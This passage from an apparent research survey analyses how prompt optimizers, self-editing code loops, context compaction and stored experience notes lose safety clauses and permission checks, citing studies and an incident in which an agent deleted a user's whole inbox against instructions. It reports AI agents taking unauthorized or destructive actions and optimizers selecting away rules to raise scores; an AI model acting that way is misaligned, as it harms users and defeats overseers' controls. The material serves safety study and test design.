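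Now let $d$ be the probability that a round's edit deletes the clause and $w$ the probability that the edited version then wins. If nothing ever restores the clause and each round's luck is independent, the probability that it survives $T$ rounds is

$$(1 - d\,w)^T$$

If one edit in ten deletes the clause, its chance of surviving 20 rounds is about 36 percent when it has no effect on the task score, 28 percent when it lowers the score by two points, and 14 percent when it lowers the score by ten. So the clause will probably disappear even when nothing selects against it. Keeping the old version when scores tie barely helps, because only about 6 percent of comparisons between equally good versions on separate sets of this size end in an exact tie.

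The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of deletion.

| Edits that delete the clause | Survival, no cost | Survival, 2-point cost | Survival, 10-point cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 82% | 78% | 68% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 28% | 14% |
| 3 in 10 | 4% | 2% | under 1% |

With tests this small, the rate at which edits delete the clause matters more than how much the clause lowers the task score. A clause that doesn't affect the score already loses half of its comparisons, so even a very large drop in score can at most double the risk of removal in each round. The deletion rate can be anything from zero to one, depending on how the optimizer model writes its edits.

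### Scoring both versions on the same tasks

Most optimizers compare candidates on the same tasks, which removes much of the noise because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them mostly unchanged. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining paired comparisons like these with averaging over repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller.

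Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the variance per task as $v = q - \Delta^2$, where $q$ is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results and $\Delta$ is the true difference in their success rates. For rewrites of one instruction, they measured $v$ between about 0.03 and 0.2, compared with 0.41 in the example above, which used separate task sets. With their values, a version that gains two points by dropping the clause wins between 67 and 88 percent of the time on 100 shared tasks, up from 62 percent with separate sets. If one edit in ten deletes the clause, its chance of surviving 20 rounds falls from 28 percent to between 16 and 25 percent.

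Better measurement makes the loss of a clause that lowers the score more likely. Suppose the clause's only effect is to turn a success into a failure on 2 percent of tasks, and the agent is otherwise perfectly consistent. On 100 shared tasks, the prompt without the clause wins whenever the set includes at least one of those tasks, which happens 87 percent of the time. Otherwise the two prompts tie. With a clause that changed no results, the prompts would always tie, so whether the clause was kept would depend on the rule for ties. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents an optimizer that breaks ties in favor of the shorter prompt, which would be the one without the clause.

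The survival formula assumes that chance affects each round independently, but most systems reuse one validation set. In the extreme case, where the agent is perfectly consistent and edits change only the clause, the comparison gives the same result every round. If the set happens to favor the clause, it survives the whole run. Otherwise, the first proposed deletion succeeds. For the two-point clause, this raises the average chance of survival from 16–25 percent to 23–41 percent.

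Reuse also causes what Hu and Tang call lock-in. A prompt that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and later candidates have to beat it. Hu and Tang suggest this could make a loop more conservative, though they did not isolate the mechanism. Lock-in would protect a clause better against a complete rewrite than against a small deletion, because a version that differs by one sentence will benefit from most of the same luck as the old prompt.

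### Luck and bundled edits in real optimizers

A two-point drop in score is well within the noise of actual prompt optimization. *SPLICE* (2026) tests a method of prompt search, and in some of its experiments the winning prompt gained 5.9 points on the tasks used for selection but 0.1 on a separate test. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised the score on 100 validation questions by 1.3 points, less than the 2.6 points that picking the best of nine equally good candidates would typically have gained by chance.

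Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on 600 items not used for selection. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of proposals improved on the version they would replace. The loops still accepted some harmful proposals that scored well by luck. At the end of the runs, the selection score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Hu and Tang class this as regressional Goodhart and compare it to the spread of slightly harmful mutations in small populations.

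Their results also show that a real edit usually changes several things at once, which the survival calculation leaves out. GEPA rewrites the whole instruction, so a version that drops a clause also adds new advice about the task. If the advice raises the score by fifteen points, the new version will win whether the clause was lowering the score by two points or not at all. The clause can be lost in the same way that a gene spreads by sitting next to a useful one, which geneticists call hitchhiking. Early in a run, when the prompt is poor and almost any rewrite helps, $w$ may be close to 1 for every clause. On one of Hu and Tang's tasks, sorting questions into categories, 75 to 100 percent of first-round candidates improved on a one-sentence starting instruction. Later on, bundling protects the clause, because most rewrites lower the score and a deletion that comes with one will usually be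 rejected too. When the starting instruction was already competent, only 5 percent of rewrites on that task improved on it, and the average rewrite lost 14 points.

### How often an edit deletes something

One deletion in ten edits is an assumption, and the true rate depends on the optimizer's design. Liu and colleagues describe GEPA as tending to add rules and caveats in every round. In their tests on seven benchmarks, GEPA's final prompts averaged 1,878 characters and ESPO's averaged 1,004. But the starting prompts averaged only 214 characters, so there was little to delete.

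ESPO generates candidates in four ways. One softens or removes rules that trigger too often, and another merges redundant rules without letting the prompt grow. A refusal condition that also blocks harmless requests triggers too often, so ESPO would target it, even though no one designed the method with safety clauses in mind. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose bad starting prompts for their benchmarks, and the one for privacy-preserving answers told the model to refuse to answer. That prompt scored 1.6 out of 100. GEPA raised the score to 58.8 and ESPO to 60.0, which they could hardly have done while the model kept refusing. MIPROv2 stayed at 1.6. Removing that instruction was right, but an optimizer can't use the score to distinguish it from a refusal that the developer wants.

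Adding running costs to the objective increases the pressure to delete. *SkillMOO* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) evolved sets of skills for coding agents, judging them by both the share of runs that passed all the tests and the cost of running the model. Of the 38 edits analyzed, 16 removed a skill, the most common type of edit. Two others cut sections of guidance that had never been used. These two edits lowered the cost without raising the pass rate, and an unused safety clause could be cut for the same reason. Gong and colleagues call these patterns exploratory. The edits came from a filtered archive, so 16 in 38 is not the rate at which the optimizer proposed removals.

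### Where the argument fails

An optimizer that only adds text cannot delete a clause. A developer can get part of the same protection by putting one section of the file off-limits. *SkillOpt* (2026), a method for improving skills, tells the optimizer model not to edit the text between two markers. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine that holds the omitted attributes constant can raise the proxy without harming the person. But the omitted attribute here is the agent's behavior, which can change even when the clause's wording doesn't. New text elsewhere can still narrow or outweigh the clause, so $d$ should include every edit that weakens it in practice.

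Selection instead favors the clause if obeying it raises the score, as a requirement to check one's work may do. In the multitask model, this is the case in which effort on one task makes the other easier. The protection is limited when tests are small. If the clause adds two points, a version without it still wins 38 percent of comparisons when each version is tested on a separate set of 100 tasks. If one edit in ten deletes the clause, it has only a 46 percent chance of surviving 20 rounds. That chance rises to 78 percent when both versions are tested on the same tasks, with the lowest variance that Hu and Tang measured. More precise tests thus make selection more reliable at keeping clauses that raise the score and removing those that lower it.

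Losing the clause may do no harm, because some executor models behave safely without it, as the Claude models mostly did in the workplace scenarios of Jia and colleagues. For these models, the clause changes little, so deleting it gains few points, and if it is lost, the cause is mainly drift. But if the developer later runs the optimized prompt on a cheaper model that needs the clause, the clause will be missing.

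Stopping early also helps. If the clause lowers the task score by two points and one in ten edits deletes it, it survives five rounds 73 percent of the time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, optimization benefits the person at first, and they prove that this holds near the starting point if the proxy covers the attributes that matter most there and the machine wastes no resources. A short search can also find only limited improvements, since the best of four random candidates is on average only about one standard deviation better than a typical one.

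Developers may give up little by stopping after the first round. When Hu and Tang had the small model Qwen3.5-4B improve a one-sentence instruction, the first round produced between 90 and 112 percent of the final gain. But a first rewrite that good will pass almost any test, so if it leaves out a safety clause, the loop will almost certainly accept the omission in the first round.

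## Validation sets that never test the rule

A test can stop a rewrite that drops a safety clause only if it includes a case where the clause changes what the model should do and gives credit for obeying it. Ordinary validation sets often have no such cases and give no credit for obeying the clause.

Suppose that one task in 200 is a binding case and a developer draws 100 tasks at random. The probability that the set contains no binding case at all is

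$$(1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 0.61$$

Most optimizers reuse one validation set for the whole run. If that set has no binding cases, the clause goes untested in every round, however many candidates the program compares. Many sets used in practice are smaller than this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of prompt optimization for contract review, compliance review and code assessment, with ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases, most of them under 20. At the same rate of binding cases, a suite of 17 would contain none 92 percent of the time.

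The developer would need 598 random tasks for a 95 percent chance of including at least one binding case. But if the score counts only completed tasks, the agent fails every binding case by obeying the clause. The clause would then lower the score on a larger set that includes such cases, though it had no effect on the score for the smaller set.

### When a correct answer counts as an error

Wahi describes how an optimizer in production responded to a penalty of this kind. The optimizer was editing the prompt of an agent that checked agreements for violations, and human reviewers supplied the labels. A bug in the program that loaded the labels marked an agreement as compliant whenever a certain string was missing from its record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The agent correctly flagged one such agreement for lacking mandatory tax clauses, but this counted as a false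 alarm because the label was wrong. The optimizer then removed the tax-compliance rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at checking agreements.

Those rules covered what the agent should look for in documents rather than what it was allowed to do, and Wahi gives no figures for the incident. Still, the optimizer could not detect that the label was wrong. A completion score that gives an agent zero for asking before a deletion sends the optimizer the same kind of signal, even when there is no bug.

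### How many binding cases a test needs

If the executor model depends on a clause, a handful of properly scored binding cases will usually reveal that the clause is gone. It takes many more to detect a clause that still works most of the time, for instance after an optimizer has narrowed it. An agent that violates the clause in a share $p$ of binding cases gets through $n$ independent cases without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper limit on the violation rate, at 95 percent confidence, after a clean result:

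$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three", which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The table applies it to a binding case that occurs once in 200 tasks.

| Binding cases, no violations | Upper limit on the violation rate | Random tasks needed to find that many cases |
|---|---|---|
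| 6 | 39% | 1,200 |
| 20 | 14% | 4,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600,000 |

Few developers could collect 60,000 tasks for this purpose, so most have to write or generate binding cases deliberately, which weakens the guarantee. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of cases puts no limit on the violation rate under another, unless there is reason to think the two are similar. For example, if every test job for the file agent involves photographs, the result may not hold for database backups.

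Generated cases also tend to resemble one another. For groups of $m$ similar cases whose results have correlation $\rho$, Kaur gives the standard correction

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 300 cases are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to roughly 3.4 percent. Running the same case several times doesn't add to $n$, but it makes the verdict on that case more reliable. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 runs on 92.5 percent of prompts, and it took three runs to reach 95 percent.

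A clean result means even less if the program tests many candidates and keeps whichever one passes. A candidate that violates the clause in 5 percent of binding cases has a 36 percent chance of passing 20 of them. If an optimizer proposes ten such candidates and their results are independent, at least one will almost certainly pass. But requiring zero violations on a large set is impractical, because an agent that obeys the clause 99 percent of the time would fail a 300-case test about 95 percent of the time. A more workable test would compare each candidate's violation rate with that of the original prompt.

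### Permission checks that the tests did not cover

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, deliberately built such a gap into an editing loop. They had language models edit short programs that carry out protected actions, such as reading session data, writing files, or acting with a user's consent. In the consent tasks, asking the simulated user cost 12 units and the action itself cost 1, so a program could avoid most of its costs by asking less often. The editor had instructions to lower costs and preserve every authorization rule. In each generation, it wrote two new versions, and the controller chose among these and the current program, accepting only versions that passed the tests. A separate record of actions showed whether each one was authorized. Programs counted as fully correct only if they also completed all the permitted work, so refusing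 everything didn't help.

For the first three generations of the main runs, the tests covered four of eight categories, leaving out state updates, reassigned permissions, boundary values and the order of operations. By the third generation, the programs for the consent tasks had cut their costs by 70.6 percent, but only 11 of 72 still acted safely. In 60 of the 61 cases where a program turned unsafe, the new version cost less than the one it replaced. Runs that used all eight categories from the start ended with no unsafe programs and still cut costs by an average of 43.4 percent across four kinds of task.

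This closely matches the argument about safety clauses, but pressure to cut costs was not the only cause of the unsafe programs. When Zhang and colleagues asked for clearer code instead of cheaper code, 30 of the 72 consent programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with 48 under the efficiency instructions. In a smaller follow-up, choosing among passing versions without regard to cost made no detectable difference to final safety, so some of the damage probably came from careless rewriting. The editor also mattered, since GPT-5.6 Sol's programs in the follow-up stayed correct throughout, even with the incomplete tests, and cut costs by about three quarters.

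### A new dependency and old scores

A complete set of tests can also become incomplete when the rules change. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used every available test from the start, then changed how permission worked. Until then, a program could safely remember that a token carried permission and check again only when the token's version number changed, which passed every test and lowered costs. The new rules let one permission depend on another, so revoking the second could invalidate the first without changing the first one's version number. A program that relied on the version number would then keep acting without permission.

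Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 became unsafe. The original programs, which checked permission every time, remained correct, as did the programs from Qwen3 Coder. The programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to skip permitted work but took no unauthorized actions. When the controller added tests for the new rules and had the editor work on the current program, every unsafe program was safe again one generation later.

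The failures lasted much longer in searches that chose programs from an archive by their recorded scores. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 such searches using components of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, two systems that store earlier programs for reuse. In 22 of the searches, recorded scores kept the same unsafe program in first place through the hundredth edit, although each archive contained a correct alternative. In one of the searches, the winner was a program from the third edit with a recorded score of 0.108. It scored zero under the current tests, and the archive already contained correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits.

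Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. One, *score refresh*, re-scored the whole archive after 20 edits and then continued the search with the new scores and feedback. The other left the search unchanged and applied the current tests only when choosing a program to run. They also checked the chosen programs on independently composed tests, which combined requests and permission changes in ways the original suite did not.

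| Method, 48 searches each | Edits | Unsafe, original suite | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical scores | 60 | 22 | 25 | 6 |
| Score refresh | 60 | 0 | 3 | 43 |
| Historical scores | 100 | 22 | 24 | 9 |
| Current tests at the final choice | 100 | 0 | 6 | 42 |

Both remedies removed every unsafe choice that the original suite could detect, but left some that it could not. One program that remained unsafe after the refresh stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission change, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the outdated decision for request B look current. The original suite never combined requests in this way.

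The current tests have to cover the program that will run. In the 72 runs of the earlier experiment, testing only the programs the editor used as starting points left 22 runs unsafe, the same number as testing no programs at all. Testing only the program chosen to run left no runs unsafe on the original suite and two unsafe on the independent tests.

### Keeping a program that has failed

Even a loop with up-to-date tests can continue to run an unsafe program. In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, $w_g$ is the program in use after generation $g$, and $A_g$ is the set of programs that pass that generation's tests. A common rule is

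$$w_g = \begin{cases} \text{the best of } A_g & \text{if any program passes} \\ w_{g-1} & \text{if none does} \end{cases}$$

The second line is sensible when the old program works and the new proposals don't. But if the old program has failed as well, the rule leaves it running. The harness loop that Wei and colleagues describe also keeps the old version when a round accepts nothing, so it could have the same problem if the old version no longer passes.

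Zhang and colleagues call this rule keep-after-rejection. In the follow-up to the main runs, it accounted for all 346 unsafe selections made after full testing began. Each time, the current program and both proposals had failed, and the controller ran the same code again. The selections came from only nine starting programs, and all but one involved Qwen3 Coder, so they were not independent failures.

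In a direct comparison of keep-after-rejection and *founder fallback*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote two possible repairs for each of 42 failed programs. Both repairs failed in 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet. In all 14 cases, keep-after-rejection left the unsafe program running, while founder fallback, which returns to the original program if no repair passes, restored safety.

*Validated rollback* looks for any earlier version that passes the current tests and pauses the agent if there is none. In the main runs, all 288 programs chosen this way were fully correct at the end, and the average savings were 43.5 percent. Ordinary editing for efficiency saved 60.9 percent but left only 193 of the 288 fully correct. These savings exclude the cost of testing, which was greater than the savings when each new version handled only one batch of work. At 100 batches per version, validated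 rollback lowered the total cost by about 35 percent.

Recovery also depended on which version the model edited next. Three other editors, Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, worked on the same kind of failed programs for six generations under keep-after-rejection. At the end, 14 of 42 programs were still unsafe when the editors worked from the failed version, compared with one when they worked from the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. The equivalent for a prompt optimizer would be to rewrite the last version that contained a working safety clause instead of asking the model to patch the current one.

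All these results concern code whose authorization rules a program could check exactly. In the experiment closest to prompt optimization, models tried to reduce token use by editing workflow notes and selecting conversation history for customer-service agents. Zhang and colleagues then inserted messages in which the customer withdrew consent. The agents proposed an unauthorized change in 63 of 672 trials before optimization and 57 of 672 after. The study shows how an optimization loop can preserve an existing failure, but it gives no evidence that optimizing prompt text makes such failures more common.

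### Building tests for each clause

A prompt optimizer needs test cases written specifically so that a rule constrains the output. *PromptPex* (2025) describes a tool that generates tests for each rule in a prompt, including inputs based on the rule's inverse that are meant to provoke a violation. Programmers can measure which lines of code their tests execute, but prompts have no comparable measure, so a developer can't easily see which clauses remain untested.

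One way to check whether a validation set tests a clause is to delete the clause and run the binding cases again. If the violation rate doesn't change, either the cases don't test the clause or the executor model behaves safely without it. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, recommend a similar check for language models that act as judges. On their platform, a judge had instructions to penalize training sets dominated by a few tasks. It returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was, and the system reported no error. The judge gave the same score when they removed every mention of imbalance from its prompt.

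The cases also need a score that rewards a correct refusal without rewarding refusal in general. *HASTE* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for adapting harnesses to new attacks, separates cases with no safe way to finish from those the agent can complete safely. It scores the first kind on safety alone and the second on both safety and task success. For the file agent, the user might refuse the deletion in one job and approve it in another. An agent that deletes without asking fails the first job, and one that never deletes fails the second.

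If the optimizer model can see the binding cases, it may write rules that fit only those cases. After reading a failed case about invoices, for example, it may add "Ask before deleting invoices" and leave other files unprotected. Xiong and colleagues therefore withhold newly generated cases from the model that edits the harness until it has made its changes. Averaged over four models, their method reduced the share of unsafe runs on held-out cases from 51.4 to 28.5 percent when it had a few real examples of the attacks, and to 35.8 percent without them. Both rates are substantial improvements, but they are still far higher than a developer could accept for a clause against deleting files.

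Small sets make overfitting hard to notice. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until the judge matched the reference scores exactly 80 percent of the time, but on all 54 directories it did so only 51.9 percent of the time. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied on 24 development cases but differed by 8 points on 120 held-out ones. Wahi's loop withholds some cases from the optimizer and uses the overall pass rate on them only as a warning of overfitting. On most suites, the withheld set had only four to eight cases, too few to detect anything but a drastic decline.

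### Regression tests and their blind spots

Software developers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that worked before. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that write their own operating rules. When an agent proposes a rule after a failure, a program outside its control replays up to three failed sessions and up to two *protected* ones, in which the agent did well on at least some measures. The rule becomes permanent only if it improves a failed session and no score falls by 0.05 or more.

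Replay eliminated 383 proposed rules. Of these, 211 fixed the failure that had prompted them but made a protected session worse. A loop that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. With at most two protected sessions per proposal, the tests probably missed other harmful rules.

All the scores in that study measured task performance, so a rule that weakened a safety clause could pass unless somebody had added binding cases to the protected sessions. Wahi's loop has a similar gap. Its last step keeps an edit if the pass rate on its training cases does not fall, and deleting a clause that none of those cases test leaves the pass rate unchanged. Another model also reviews every edit, and mechanical checks look for problems such as too many edits or a broken output format, but not for missing safety clauses.

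Testing edits one at a time can also miss a gradual decline. As the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70 in one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, the agent went from outperforming an unmodified version on average to trailing it by about the same margin. Every rule had passed its own test or trial. A separate check replayed stored sessions under the whole set of rules, but it flagged a problem only if a single session's score fell by at least 0.05, and the decline consisted of smaller losses spread over many tasks. A safety clause could also lose its effect gradually as an optimizer adds competing advice. Fu and colleagues list improvement without regression as an open problem for agent harnesses.

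### What a rollback restores

Ren and colleagues trace rollback, the undoing of self-modifications that don't help, to Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which reversed a program's changes to itself if they failed to speed up its long-term gain in reward. If the reward is a task score, however, rollback would also reverse a change that lowered the score by restoring a safety clause. Rollback protects the clause only if the test that triggers it includes cases where the clause changes what the model should do.

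A developer choosing which version to restore also needs scores from the current tests. GEPA scores each candidate when it joins the pool, so a developer who adds binding cases partway through a run would have to score the whole pool again. Otherwise, prompts without the clause would keep the lead they gained on the old tests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, applying current tests to the archived programs before choosing one to run increased the number of test runs by 23 percent. Returning to the last version that had passed all the old tests would have avoided the extra runs, but 20 of 72 such versions were unsafe under the new rules.

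Sometimes no stored version passes. Zhang and colleagues created this situation in 24 searches by adding a requirement that even the original program did not meet. Pausing the agent prevented unauthorized actions while the editor looked for a repair. The editor found one in the first generation in 23 searches and in the second generation in the other search. Other systems might take much longer, and a paused agent does no useful work.

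Developers should also keep exact copies of old prompts instead of asking a model to reconstruct them. Wang and Qi found that restoring a stored prompt returned an agent's behavior to its earlier level, within the normal variation between runs. When a model wrote the reversal, the share of tasks with the same result as before the change was 16 percentage points lower than normal variation would explain.

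Restoring an exact copy of the original prompt can't undo what the agent did in the meantime. While the edited prompts in Wang and Qi's experiment were in use, they changed the outcome of 17 percent of airline customer-service tasks beyond normal variation, some for the better and some for the worse. If the file agent loses its clause on Monday and a rollback restores it on Friday, the agent will again ask before deleting anything, but the files it deleted in between may be permanently lost.

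## Rules lost without any reward pressure

A safety clause can also disappear when no score is involved. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue explained in a post, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, during which the agent lost her instruction.

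A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches the limit, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Nobody ranks the summaries by task score, so a rule missing from one was not removed by selection for higher scores. An optimizer model that rewrites a prompt can omit a clause in the same way, and an experimenter who compares only the first and last versions could easily attribute the loss to such selection.

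Wang and colleagues ran a similar inbox clean-up 100 times. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the approval rule. Across their wider tests, the compaction methods kept an average of 17 percent of side constraints.

### What summaries leave out

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured this kind of loss in seven models. Each scenario starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continues with a long series of harmless tasks, and ends with a request that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After a single compaction, models broke it in 30 percent of runs. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.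 Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47 percent of runs on average.

The missing rule explains the violations better than conversation length does. Chen had three models judge whether each of 81 summaries kept the rule, and took the majority verdict. The agent broke the rule in 40 percent of the 63 runs where the summary omitted it, and in none of the 18 where the summary kept it. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule throughout a long conversation without compaction. It broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when Chen gave it a summary with the rule cut out, and in none when he put the rule back.

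The loss also depended on how the harness shortened the conversation:

| Method | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Keep only the most recent turns | 38% |
| Summarize in several layers | 36% |
| Have a model write one summary | 26% |
| Keep the oldest and the newest turns | 0% |

The last method worked because the rule came at the start of the conversation. A rule that the user added halfway through would not have the same protection.

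Repeated compaction raised violations from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a similar accumulation in long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the model was explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule rarely returns. The same is true of an optimizer that always edits its latest prompt.

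### The writer of the summary matters most

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the share of runs that broke one of five company rules, with 15 runs in each cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked robust when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rules in about half of the runs when another model wrote them. The choice of summarizer affected violations more than the choice of agent did, with average rates ranging from 9 to 60 percent across summarizers and from 29 to 55 percent across agents. Chen's conclusion that violations follow the summarizer and not the agent is a little too strong, since the rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33 to 93 percent depending on the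 agent. The optimizer model has the summarizer's role in a prompt-editing loop, so replacing it could change how often clauses disappear even if the executor model, the tasks and the score stay the same.

Chen's nine rules include five *soft* ones, which are specific to an organization, such as a spending limit of $100 or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four are *hard* safety norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the soft rules and by 6 for the hard ones. Models often refuse requests that violate hard norms without being told to, so a summary can omit these norms with little effect on behavior. The smaller increase therefore doesn't show that the summaries preserved them better. The file agent's duty to ask before deleting is closer to a soft rule, because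 deleting files is normal work that only this instruction restricts.

Placing a rule in the system message, which many harnesses leave out of compaction, prevented its loss entirely in Chen's tests. But prompt optimizers often rewrite the system message, and in that case placing a clause there does not protect it.

Agents can break a rule that is missing from their context even under little pressure. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied urgency and the omission of rules separately in 1,200 simulated runs of office and technical work. Adding urgency to the prompt raised the rate of unauthorized actions by 3.2 percentage points on average, while leaving the rules out of the summary raised it by 22.8. In a further comparison, the rate was 0 percent when the summary kept the rules and 87 percent when it omitted them. The study removed the rules on purpose, so these figures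 measure the effect of losing a rule, not how often summaries lose one. Urgency in a prompt also differs from selection by score. Still, the results mean that an unauthorized action after optimization is weak evidence that pressure to perform caused it.

### When a rewrite discards nearly everything

A model can shrink a text that it has been asked to improve. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this, which it calls *context collapse*. An agent worked through AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, and a model rewrote the agent's collected advice in full after each step. At step 60 the advice was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. One step later the advice was 122 tokens long and accuracy had fallen to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent that the agent achieved with no advice.

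Selection on task score can't explain this loss, because the rewrite lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. A loop that compared the two versions' scores would probably have rejected the shorter one. It would be less likely to catch a rewrite that kept all the useful advice and dropped only a safety clause. This was a single run and the lost text was task advice, so it shows how much a full rewrite can discard but not how often it drops safety clauses.

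Zhang, Hu and their coauthors store advice as separate entries instead. A model writes small additions, and ordinary code merges them into the existing text, so the model cannot lose an entry by failing to copy it. This protects the wording of a clause, but the text around it keeps growing.

### Successes that outweigh an intact rule

An agent that saves notes on how it completed past tasks gradually fills its prompt with examples of getting things done. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how such notes affect safety. Their agents collected notes only from harmless tasks, then received harmful requests with the three most relevant notes in the prompt. With a fixed store of notes, all seven models complied with harmful requests more often on all three benchmarks, although their weights hadn't changed.

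In a second set of experiments, the agents added notes as they worked. To rule out an effect of prompt length, Zhao, Zhang and their coauthors also replaced the notes with longer general instructions. These are the harmful-compliance rates on BrowserART, a test with 100 harmful browser tasks:

| Model | Without notes | With notes | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
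| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone had little effect. This control isn't perfectly neutral, since the longer instructions contained extra clarifications and constraints that could have made the agents more careful. But the notes had a larger effect when the prompt contained more of them, which supports the explanation that their content pushed the agents toward acting.

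Annotators examined cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed most of these cases to directions for carrying out actions, including generic steps such as opening something and placing an object inside. In 18 to 39 percent of the cases in the household tests, however, the notes had mainly fixed the format of the agent's answer, so it could complete a task it had previously failed for technical reasons. That part of the increase in unsafe responses reflects greater ability, not a weaker tendency to refuse.

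*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a larger effect in a coding agent. After the agent spent three rounds collecting strategies from ordinary programming tasks, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and its harmful-compliance rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

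Both studies mainly tested refusals that models had learned in training. The household prompt that Zhao, Zhang and their coauthors print as an example contains no safety clause. The same notes would plausibly weaken an explicit clause, but an instruction written for that exact case might hold up better. When the researchers added notes about refusing harmful tasks, compliance with harmful requests rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks.

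Reward can also play a part when rules are outweighed. In a simulated customer-service run by Shao and colleagues, the agent behaved consistently until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It stored the episode, and by round 60 its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. The rating shaped its behavior through memory, even though no program had compared two versions of the agent. The notes from harmless tasks are a clearer example of rules lost without reward pressure than this run, or than a skill that preserves an unsafe shortcut because the task succeeded.

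### Telling neglect from selection

Lossy rewriting affects some instructions more than others, although in principle only reward pressure should remove clauses faster because they lower task reward. Salle and colleagues traced 269 instructions through compaction in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues found that summaries were also more likely to keep a constraint if the user had marked it as important or given it recently.

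Refusal conditions and confirmation steps are among the clauses most likely to lower a task score, and summaries also tend to lose them. An experiment that compared them with formatting rules could therefore find that they disappear sooner even if the score had no influence. A safer design keeps the clause the same and changes how much it lowers the score. For the file agent, one set of jobs could include the six deletions and another could include none, so that the same instruction to ask before deleting, in the same position, lowers the score only in the first set.

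The experiment also needs a control that accepts rewrites at random, at the scored loop's acceptance rate for that round. The optimizer model gets the same instructions, tasks and feedback as before. Without selection, any trend must come from the rewriting itself, a principle that *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) applies to programs that language models rewrite. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) includes a close precedent, in which every working new version of a self-editing coding agent replaced the old one. The agent's score started at 0.20 and never exceeded 0.233 in 80 rounds, whereas a run with selection reached 0.50.

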